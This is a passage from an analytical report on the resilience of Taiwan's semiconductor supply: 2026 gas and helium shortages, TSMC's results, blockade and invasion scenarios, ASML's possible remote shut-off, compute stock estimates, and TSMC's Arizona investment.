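### Replacing the gas and helium

CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, found other cargoes within weeks. Suppliers in the United States, Australia and elsewhere redirected ships to Taiwan, including some that had been heading for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that those two countries apparently cooperated, partly because they wanted Taiwan to keep making chips.

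The replacement gas was expensive. CPC had to buy it on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes at the current price. Taiwan's economy ministry expected its oil and gas bills to rise by about $6.5 billion by June or July. In April CPC raised its gas price by 42% for electricity producers but by only 5% for industrial users, and left household prices unchanged. Taipower, the state electricity company, expected to pay about $315 million more a month for fuel and could not pass the cost on, because the government had ruled out higher electricity prices before the local elections in November.

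The state therefore paid most of the cost of keeping factories supplied. It planned to put $11 billion of new capital into CPC over four years. It also proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. For September, CPC again held its prices for households and industry but charged electricity producers 5.83% more, according to Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026).

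Chip companies and their gas suppliers dealt with the helium shortage largely by themselves. Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, planned to draw on its underground storage in Europe, and the industry bought more from the United States and Canada. Fabs could not keep large stockpiles because liquid helium slowly boils away in storage. Cargoes that had left the Gulf before the war lasted until early April. A longer sea route would have added about two weeks to each journey, and more helium would have boiled away on the way.

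Recycling helium helped to close the gap. TSMC had expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, especially the one in 2021. Simorre cites recovery rates of up to 80 to 90%, while the Global Taiwan Institute gives 60 to 75% for Taiwanese chipmakers generally. A fab that recovers 60% of its helium must buy four times as much fresh helium as one that recovers 90%. Smaller companies often have no recycling equipment, and some lost part of their profit margin as the price of helium nearly doubled in places.

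The crisis also changed Taiwan's plans for electricity. The governing party, which had phased out nuclear power, was already reconsidering when the war began. In March 2026 President Lai Ching-te defended a possible restart, citing carbon emissions, energy security and AI's demand for electricity. Taipower applied that month to renew the Maanshan plant's licence. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take from several months to a year and a half. Meanwhile, the government asked one coal-fired plant to generate more.

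Taiwan is turning to the United States for more of its gas. The US supplied about 10% of Taiwan's LNG in 2025. The energy bureau told Simorre that it wanted 15 to 20% by 2029, and the economy minister has mentioned 25%. In October CPC agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan project and buy 6 million tonnes of gas a year from it (Focus Taiwan, *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project*, 2026). That gas will reach Taiwan in 2032 at the earliest (Focus Taiwan, *台湾中油、アラスカLNG600万トンを毎年調達へ 経済部が発表 最大44億米ドルを投資*, 2026).

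### Whether TSMC lost any output

The disruption lasted long enough to exhaust any pre-war stocks. Only nine loaded LNG carriers left the Gulf in the 100 days to 8 June, according to MarineLink's *Fifth Qatari-Controlled LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz Strait* (2026). Before the war, about three passed through the strait each day, or about 300 over the same length of time.

Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June under an extended ceasefire but declared the strait shut again within days (MarineLink, *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps*, 2026). At the time, CPC hoped to receive Qatari gas from early September (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). But on 7 July an attack hit a Qatari tanker, and Qatar largely stopped exporting through the strait. A single cargo left at the end of the month (The National, *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait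 of Hormuz since tanker attack*, 2026). Ship-tracking data showed no Qatari-linked LNG carriers passing through in August.

LNG traffic through Hormuz picked up in September. gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026) reported at least four loaded carriers in a week, about a fifth of the normal number. That article and MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) named destinations in India, Pakistan and China. Taiwan therefore probably went without most of its Qatari gas for about seven months. Asian gas prices in September were the highest since 2022.

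TSMC's results for the year show no sign of lost production:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | TSMC's main explanation for the change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | Lower costs, fuller fabs, exchange rate |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | Lower costs, fuller fabs |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | Start-up costs of 2 nm production |

In April TSMC warned investors that some chemicals and gases would probably cost more, but expected no near-term disruption to its operations. Its margin then rose. In July TSMC explained its results without mentioning energy or the Middle East, and correctly predicted that 2 nm production would lower the margin in the third quarter.

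Revenue in that quarter exceeded the top of TSMC's forecast. The company's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days because it was shipping more wafers, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC (2026) announced that August revenue was 53% higher than a year earlier.

Other chipmakers coped too. TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks of war. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the measures it had taken to secure supplies to cost it about half a percentage point of margin each quarter.

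TSMC does not publish the output of each fab, so its rapid growth could hide a small loss. But its 3 nm and 5 nm lines were full in the second quarter, and a full fab cannot easily make up for lost weeks. A substantial loss of AI chips would almost certainly have shown up in these figures.

Some people in the industry told Simorre that if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, chipmakers might give priority to their most profitable customers, leaving carmakers and electronics companies short. There was no sign of this by the autumn at TSMC, whose revenue from car chips rose by 23% in the third quarter. A shortage would probably appear first at smaller foundries that make cheaper chips and recycle less helium.

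### Why a blockade would be harder

Taiwan's own ports stayed open during the closure, which cut off the source of about 16% of its electricity. A blockade could stop nearly all its imported fuel at once. CSIS calculated that Taiwan would then run out of gas in about ten days, and CPC needed longer than that to rearrange its deliveries in 2026.

CPC could also solve its problem with money, because many sellers were willing to supply Taiwan and it could outbid poorer buyers. In a blockade, money would not help if shipowners refused to make the voyage or Chinese forces stopped them. Japan and South Korea gave up cargoes when this meant little more than expense and inconvenience. They would have to weigh such help differently if it meant sending ships through a Chinese exclusion zone.

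The crisis also did not force Taiwan to choose between electricity for homes and electricity for factories, a choice that the CSIS team and the FDD players made differently. Low gas prices for industry in 2026 suggest that the government wants to protect manufacturers, but Taiwan had enough electricity for everyone. The government might decide differently if hospitals were running short of power.

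Some of Taiwan's new energy plans would help more than others in a blockade. American gas does not pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but it still has to reach terminals on Taiwan's west coast. A nuclear reactor can run for about 18 months on one load of fuel, and coal is much easier to store than LNG. Recycling would make any remaining helium last longer. But the losses at CPC and Taipower leave less money for gas storage and a stronger grid, which Taiwan would need most in a blockade.

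Beijing also used the crisis to promote unification, which it said would solve Taiwan's shortages of electricity, gas and oil. Taiwan got through the year without accepting that help, although it was never cut off from other suppliers.

### Earthquakes and short shocks

Wafers spend months in a fab, so an interruption lasting seconds can ruin weeks of work. The latest EUV machines each use about a megawatt of power, and TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2026) warns that unstable electricity threatens yields as well as output. Taiwan's earthquakes provide the best record of how TSMC recovers from sudden interruptions.

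On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. TSMC told investors two weeks later that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The fabs did not lose power, and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter. It put the loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance.

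On 21 January 2025, a weaker earthquake of magnitude 6.4 struck Chiayi in the south, much closer to Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its chips for AI accelerators. Sizeable aftershocks followed. TSMC again had no structural damage, but it reported a larger loss of about NT$5.3 billion after insurance and said first-quarter revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast range. The loss was still less than 1% of the quarter's revenue. TSMC did not say how many wafers it had scrapped in either earthquake.

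These shocks were short. Staff could return to work within hours, suppliers could send engineers and spare parts, and the grid still worked. During a blockade, an earthquake of the same strength could close a fab for much longer if a single critical part had to come from abroad. Unlike an earthquake, a gradual fuel shortage would give TSMC time to finish or set aside its wafers before switching off the machines.

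### Chinese exercises around Taiwan

China held at least six large exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025. They began as a response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and came to include more of what a quarantine or blockade would require:

| Date | Name | What Chinese forces practised |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | None | Firing missiles from the mainland into closed sea zones around the island |
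| April 2023 | Joint Sword | Encirclement and simulated strikes, with an aircraft carrier to the east |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Encirclement, with coast guard patrols near outlying islands |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Blocking ports, while the coast guard circled Taiwan |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Intercepting ships and striking mock ports and energy plants |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Blockading the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, with rocket fire closer to the island |

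The growing role of the coast guard suggests that China wants the option of a quarantine as well as a war. In its April 2025 exercise, China also practised attacks on energy plants. In the CSIS war games, bombing the power system did more lasting damage than stopping ships.

None of the exercises caused a lasting interruption to trade. In August 2022, ships went around the closed zones and some arrived late, but Taiwan's main ports stayed open. South Korean airlines cancelled some flights for a day or two. TSMC had record monthly revenue that August, 17% more than in July. The December 2025 exercise affected aviation more, and Taiwan's authorities expected it to delay or divert more than 100,000 international passengers. Flight disruptions matter to the chip trade because finished chips usually leave Taiwan by air.

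Shipping companies knew that each exercise would end within days, so they had little reason to abandon their routes. China was also not trying to stop them. The exercises are good evidence of what Chinese forces have practised, but they hardly test how shipowners would respond to a real blockade.

The Strait of Hormuz is a better test of that. Before the war, 125 to 140 ships passed through it each day. Iran kept the others away by attacking only a minority of them, and after one Qatari tanker was hit in July, visible LNG traffic almost vanished for weeks. This supports the assumption in the CSIS games that commercial shipping would largely stop after China seized a few vessels.

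Some traffic continued, however. Some captains switched off their transponders, and oil producers moved a lot of crude through the strait on their own ships before transferring it to other tankers. The same method is harder with LNG because the fuel is so cold, according to gCaptain. Taiwan relies on gas for nearly half its electricity, so LNG is the cargo it would miss first, and it is also one of the hardest to smuggle past a blockade.

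### Nexperia and the limits of legal control

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, many of them for cars. It makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packages about 70% of the finished chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's major decisions for a year, without the state taking ownership. He feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and gave an independent administrator control of Wingtech's shares in the company.

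Within days, the Netherlands had all the legal authority it needed over the headquarters, but it could not make the Dongguan plant deliver chips. China banned exports from the plant on 4 October. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to follow local managers and disregard orders from the Netherlands. Later that month, the headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the subsidiary had not paid for them. The headquarters was left with wafers but without most of its packaging capacity, and the Dongguan plant lost its main source of wafers to package.

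Carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output elsewhere in North America, and German manufacturers warned of stoppages. China began allowing some exports again after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. These steps eased the shortage, but the company remained split. The Chinese subsidiary sought wafers from domestic suppliers, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

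One party can therefore have legal control of a chip company while another controls how its plants run. This could happen to TSMC if, for example, a government took charge of its headquarters but its foreign subsidiaries, engineers or suppliers refused to cooperate. TSMC's production crosses borders too, since most processors from its Arizona fab still need packaging in Taiwan. A new authority in Taipei could withhold that packaging from American customers without controlling the Arizona fab.

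The Nexperia dispute was easier to contain than a disruption at TSMC would be. Nexperia uses old manufacturing processes, and several competitors sell similar parts, although carmakers need time to test and approve them. Chinese foundries can also make wafers for such simple chips. TSMC's leading-edge production has no such substitutes, and an occupied fab would still depend on foreign suppliers. Because there was no armed conflict, Nexperia's plants kept their workers and equipment throughout the dispute, but they still could not maintain normal supply once the two halves of the company stopped working together.

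## Whether China could run captured fabs, and what their loss would do

An invader who took TSMC's fabs undamaged would hold the buildings, the machines and any chemicals and spare parts in stock. Production needs much more, most of which comes from companies abroad or from people who could refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN (2022) that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and help diagnosing faults.

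### What a fab needs to keep running

TSMC does not publish its stocks of parts and chemicals, so outsiders cannot say exactly how long a fab would last without deliveries. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Input | When its loss would matter | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once | Anyone able to damage the grid |
| Engineers and technicians | Within days | The staff themselves, by leaving, refusing to work or working badly |
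| High-bandwidth memory | Within weeks, for accelerators only | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and their governments |
| Specialty chemicals and gases | When stocks run out, probably within weeks or a few months | Mainly Japanese suppliers and their government |
| Service and parts for EUV machines | Within weeks or months, one machine after another | ASML, the Dutch government and the United States |
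| Service and parts for other machines | Gradually, as parts wear out | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; Tokyo Electron in Japan |
| Design software and customers' designs | When the fab needs a new product | American software companies; Nvidia, Apple and other customers |

China could supply some of what the fabs need itself. After a conquest, it could ship fuel to Taiwan's power stations, and it produces large amounts of neon, which some lithography lasers use. The fabs would still have the photomasks for chips already in production, so China could try to print existing designs without the customers' help.

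EUV machines are probably the hardest input to replace. Anonymous sources in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* say the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, and ASML confirmed to The Register that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. TSMC's staff do some of the routine maintenance under joint service contracts, so an occupier with their cooperation might keep some machines running for a while by taking parts from others. Liu told CNN that during the pandemic, TSMC's engineers used augmented-reality headsets to work with colleagues in the Netherlands and California. The fabs can evidently manage with few visits from suppliers, but nobody has tried to run them without any outside help.

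Liu's statement goes too far if it means that captured fabs would produce nothing. American companies are not allowed to maintain restricted equipment in China, but Chinese fabs have kept using it. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that a Chinese foundry had made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. An occupier would have the best chance of restarting TSMC's many older lines in Taiwan, which do not need EUV and resemble the ones Chinese engineers already run. The 5 nm and 3 nm lines that make AI accelerators would be much harder to restart, and even if one worked, finished accelerators would still need memory from South Korea.

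But Chinese fabs have had help that an occupier might not get. Hawkins and Leonard report in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* that the Netherlands and Japan have resisted American requests to stop their engineers from servicing restricted equipment already in China. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban such servicing for one important type of ASML machine. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An invasion would put far more pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments, but they would still have to decide to withhold service and then enforce that for years.

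### Whether ASML could switch the machines off

In May 2024, anonymous sources told Bloomberg News that ASML could shut down TSMC's EUV machines remotely. They said ASML had told the Dutch government this, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that week that "it can be done". Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) makes clear that he was speaking about any machine connected to the internet, though his remark seemed to confirm the story. TNW (2024) found a statement on ASML's website that its software "steers and controls" its machines, and guessed that the code might include a kill switch. Neither Wu's remark nor TNW's guess is evidence that ASML has installed one at TSMC.

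There is better evidence that ASML can monitor its machines. In 2026 American officials feared that an EUV machine had reached China, and ASML circulated a document in Washington to show that none had. In it, ASML listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and said it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". But this does not show that ASML could stop a machine in a captured fab. Soldiers could cut the fab's internet connection before anyone sent a shut-off command, and the machines would then stop only if they were designed to do so when they lost contact. ASML has not said publicly whether they are.

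If a shut-off exists, one advantage over explosives is that ASML could presumably reverse it after the crisis. It would also affect only the EUV machines, so the older lines could keep running. Refusing service and parts would have much the same effect more slowly, and an occupier could not prevent it by disconnecting the machines from the network.

### American talk of destroying the fabs and Taiwan's reply

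Some Americans have talked about destroying the fabs to keep them from China, as McKinney and Harris proposed in 2021. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands", according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). He compared the power China would gain by capturing them intact to that of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel (Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*). In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, suggested telling China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who was at the same event, immediately objected.

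None of them was speaking for the US government. The closest thing to evidence of an official plan is an October 2022 Bloomberg report, in which an unnamed American official described contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its facilities. Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then the defence minister, said the military's war games had never included evacuating the engineers. After Moulton's remark, Chiu said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported.

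Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in 2022 that destroying the fabs was unnecessary because production would stop once suppliers such as ASML stopped supplying them. Even if China owned TSMC, he said, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg" (Taiwan News). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau*, which covers the same hearing, also lists Applied Materials, KLA and makers of ultra-pure materials among the suppliers China would need.

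O'Brien and Chen cannot both be right, because capturing the fabs would give China a monopoly only if they worked. If Chen is right that they would not, bombing them would mainly hurt Taiwan. Chen and Liu had an obvious interest in telling Beijing that the fabs would be worthless to it. But their argument is stronger than O'Brien's for leading-edge chips, because outsiders can check which companies supply the machines and China has no replacement for several of them. It is weaker for older chips, and it depends on the suppliers' governments staying united.

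### Four ways control could change

A fab could survive a crisis and still stop producing if its staff or suppliers were missing. The routes differ mainly in which of these are left:

| Route | Fabs | Workforce | Foreign suppliers | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Undamaged, but short of power and materials | In place | Willing, but unable to deliver | Denial while it lasts |
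| Invasion that damages the fabs | Out of action for years | Scattered | No reason to return | Denial |
| Invasion that leaves the fabs intact | Undamaged | Partly in place, perhaps under coercion | Probably barred by sanctions | Denial at the leading edge; perhaps capture of older lines |
| Settlement under pressure | Running | Mostly in place at first | In place unless governments order them out | Capture is possible |

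Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list 13 ways in which a conflict over Taiwan could reduce TSMC's output for Western AI companies. In nine of them, the fabs stop because someone sabotages them, fighting destroys them, suppliers disable the machines, or the fabs run short of staff or inputs. The possible saboteurs include TSMC's employees and China itself, which might wreck the fabs if it was about to lose the island again. The fabs keep running and send their chips to China in only one of the 13. The list illustrates how many things an invader would have to prevent, but it gives no separate probabilities, so it does not imply a one-in-13 chance of capture.

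Even if only a settlement could keep the suppliers, most of the workforce could also remain after an invasion that left the fabs intact. Most of TSMC's tens of thousands of employees in Taiwan could not leave during a war, and many would need their wages afterwards. An occupier could also threaten them or their families. But raising yields takes care and initiative, and a resentful engineer could do a lot of damage without anyone being able to prove it was deliberate.

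The suppliers make the bigger difference. ASML could hardly send engineers to a fab that Chinese troops had just seized, even if its government allowed it. If Taiwan's government had instead agreed to new terms with Beijing, ASML's engineers might already be on site under valid contracts, with no obvious date to stop work. The Dutch and Japanese governments have been reluctant to ban servicing in mainland China, so they might well be reluctant to ban it in Taiwan if there had been no fighting.

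The United States would probably be quicker to act. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Washington stopped treating the city separately from mainland China for export controls. Treating Taiwan the same way would cut TSMC off from American machines and software. But the American economy did not depend on Hong Kong's factories, whereas cutting off TSMC would stop Nvidia's supply. Washington would have to choose between damaging its own AI industry and leaving the fabs running under a government that answered at least partly to Beijing. A settlement is therefore the most plausible route to the kind of leverage O'Brien fears.

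Even then, China might not keep the lead it had acquired. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include two cases in which the fabs survive a peaceful takeover, but investment in new ones stops because of uncertainty or because Beijing takes the profits. If engineers emigrated and ASML withheld its newest machines, the fabs could go on making the same chips as in the year of the settlement while rivals elsewhere caught up.

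A blockade could lead to any of the other three outcomes. If it ended quickly, suppliers would return and most production could resume. If Taiwan gave in, the blockade would lead to the settlement.

### What China could learn from the fabs

Even disabled machines could help Chinese engineers build their own. In late 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine partly from components of older ASML systems. According to TrendForce (2025), which summarized the report, the prototype generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Former ASML employees reportedly worked on the project under false names, and a source said it would have been impossible without them (heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*).

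In that project, people who knew the machines were at least as important as the parts. TSMC's fabs have both. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other company, and an occupier could take some apart while trying to run the rest. Its maintenance staff know which parts fail and how to adjust them. The fabs' computers also hold recipes, measurements and years of records of what went wrong. These might be more immediately useful to a company like SMIC, because some of that knowledge would help it raise yields on the machines it already has.

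But taking a machine apart does not show how to manufacture its components. The mirrors in ASML's machines come from the German company Zeiss, which spent decades learning to polish them accurately enough. China's progress in 2026 has been real but uneven. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that China had begun producing its own immersion machines, the type one generation older than EUV, but that EUV was still years from production. In October a Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*), whereas ASML's production machines use sources of at least 250 watts. Jo (2026) reached a similar judgement that month in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

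China would probably have to study the machines in Taiwan. ASML says customers cannot move an EUV machine without its help, because the handling is so specialised. American officials have claimed that ASML shipped equipment for transporting the machines to China, but they declined to show proof, and ASML denies it.

Captured machines and staff could help China develop its own EUV machines sooner, perhaps by several years if the engineers cooperated, but they would not produce many AI chips in the meantime.

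### Who would lose more

If nobody could run the leading-edge fabs, the balance of AI power would depend on the chips each side already had and could still make elsewhere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that an invasion would set Western AI back far more than Chinese AI. They point out that China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the United States did through the whole CHIPS Act, its 2022 subsidy law. They write that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI and might even make it the world's only superpower.

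The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, because Western companies would lose nearly all their new accelerators and China has already lost most of its access to them. Whether China would then pull ahead depends on how many chips it can make itself, and it now makes few. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

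Estimates of the chips' performance vary. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, at about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of it between the H100 and the faster H200. It also reports that the chip has 2.8 times the performance of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but that comparison uses a number format the H20 does not support. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which uses much more electricity. Even so, its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

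### A stock-and-flow example

Chips already in data centres would keep working if Taiwan's fabs stopped. The computing power each side has installed is its stock, and what it adds each year is its flow. A worked example can show how long a rival with its own fabs would need to catch up.

The unit is the H100-equivalent, which analysts calculate by dividing a chip's peak operations per second in an 8-bit number format by an H100's (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). It ignores differences in memory, networking and software, which mostly favour Nvidia.

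| Quantity | Millions of H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 | Estimate from Epoch AI's sales data |
| World additions in 2025 | 13.3 | The stock tripled, so two-thirds of it was new |
| World additions in 2026 | 33.3 | Assumes 2.5 times as many as in 2025 |
| China's stock, end of 2025 | 1 | About 5% of the world stock |
| China's additions in 2026 | 1.3 | Assumes 4% of world additions |
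| China's stock, end of 2026 | 2.3 | Sum of the two previous rows |
| Everyone else's stock, end of 2026 | 51 | World total of 53.3 minus China's |

The figure of 20 million comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which added up Epoch AI's estimates of American companies' chip sales since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an earlier count of more than 15 million. The tripling comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and China's share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The assumption for 2026 continues a trend Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The 4% assumption is generous to Huawei, because Nvidia is not the world's only supplier, but it leaves some room for smaller Chinese designers.

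Now suppose that Taiwan's output stops on 1 January 2027 and that China's domestic output then grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, China's stock is

2.3 + 1.3 × (*g* + *g*² + … + *gᵗ*)

The table shows when this would overtake everyone else's stock. The first column of results assumes that nobody outside China gets any new chips. The next also assumes that both sides retire 15% of their chips each year. The last assumes that nobody retires any chips and that plants outside Taiwan and China supply 3.2 million H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of what the rest of the world added in 2026.

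| China's yearly output | No new chips elsewhere | No new chips elsewhere, 15% retired each year | 3.2 million new chips a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.3 million | 36.5 years | 11.5 years | Never |
| Grows by 50% a year | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 7.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 4.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

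Annual production would change much faster than the total stock of chips. If China doubled its output in 2027, it would make 2.7 million H100-equivalents that year, almost as many as everyone else in the last column. It would still own less than a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of the year. Had the trend continued without the crisis, the rest of the world's stock would have grown from 51 million to about 131 million H100-equivalents by then. Hendrycks and his co-authors are therefore right that the West would lose far more than China, but China would need several years to turn that loss into a lead.

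The result depends mainly on China's growth rate. Doubling China's initial stock shortens the 4.2 years by less than a month. To catch up in that time, China would have to make about 21 million H100-equivalents in 2030, nearly two-thirds of what the world added in 2026. It would have to do so without ASML's EUV machines or new memory from South Korea. Epoch AI regards high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main bottleneck and does not expect Chinese manufacturing to expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030.

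A war could also reduce China's own production. Chinese fabs use Japanese chemicals and still buy many of ASML's immersion machines. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If sanctions cut off these supplies, China's output might stay flat or fall, which would put it closer to the top row of the table. Chinese companies would presumably lose access to American cloud services too. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 9 million were available for anyone to rent, and Chinese customers have rented some of them.

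Other countries would also try to rebuild. The 2021 study by Varas and colleagues estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years or more, about as long as China would need to catch up in the fastest cases. The last column assumes that production outside Taiwan never grows, so it is probably too favourable to China after the first few years.

The side with more total computing power would not necessarily have the better AI. With about 5% of the world's computing power, Chinese developers have produced models that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick placed only a few months behind American ones in 2025. China might therefore match the United States in the quality of its models long before it did in chips. It would find it harder to serve as many people and businesses as the United States could, since running models at scale takes a lot of computing power.

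### How long AI development would be delayed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders focused more on a delay for everyone than on who would win. Their 2023 contest essay estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of ten conditions, including that no war derails progress. They expect an invasion of Taiwan to cut TSMC's output for AI drastically "for many years", because other foundries could not take over quickly.

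Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on other forecasters for the risk of war. Six "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a median probability of 14% that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the probability over 15 years is 36% (1 − 0.86³). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 if the world is on course for such AI, partly because rivals might attack to stop it. They estimate a 75% chance that such a war would delay the AI beyond 2042. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war prevents it from arriving in time.

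Their 40% is a judgement and includes wars unrelated to Taiwan. They acknowledge that the 75% depends heavily on timing, because an invasion would cause a long delay only if it came before the world had built enough hardware. They advise readers who expect such AI within five or ten years to reduce the estimate substantially.

The stock of AI hardware has grown greatly since they wrote. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, which implies a stock of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. In the worked example, that stock reaches 53 million by the end of 2026, about 30 times as much. An invasion now would still stop most of the growth AI companies are planning, and it could delay by years an AI system that needed several times today's computing power. But developers would still have far more computing power for new research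 and training than after an invasion in 2023.

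## The move of TSMC production to the United States

If the world lost Taiwan's fabs, the drop in AI hardware supply would also depend on how much production had already moved elsewhere. TSMC's largest project outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona, where one fab is making chips and the company plans to build many more. The US government has used subsidies, and more recently tariffs, to get TSMC to build there.

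### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020 as a single fab costing $12 billion. By 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs and $65 billion, and the CHIPS Act contributed $6.6 billion in grants. In March 2025, after President Trump had threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, TSMC promised another $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

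In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called for a "50-50 split" in chip production between Taiwan and the United States. Techovedas' *TSMC Accelerates Arizona Fab to 2027* lists this demand among the pressures on TSMC. Lutnick argued that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it depended on the island for nearly all its advanced chips. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief trade negotiator, replied within days that her team had never agreed to such a split and would not.

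Taiwan and the United States concluded a broader deal on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it capped US duties on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI plants, and Taiwan would offer another $250 billion in credit guarantees. A formal trade agreement followed in February. Taiwan also agreed to remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers and planned to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and crude oil by 2029, according to the US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Taiwan's legislature still had to review the agreement.

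In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion and four plants to its US plan, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants.

Some of the official totals are inflated. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* describes the Taiwanese government's credit guarantees as "$250 billion of additional Taiwan investment", but the government pays lenders only if a borrower cannot repay them. On 4 December, when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, C.C. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion and Trump put the company's total investment at $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the money it announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365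 billion.

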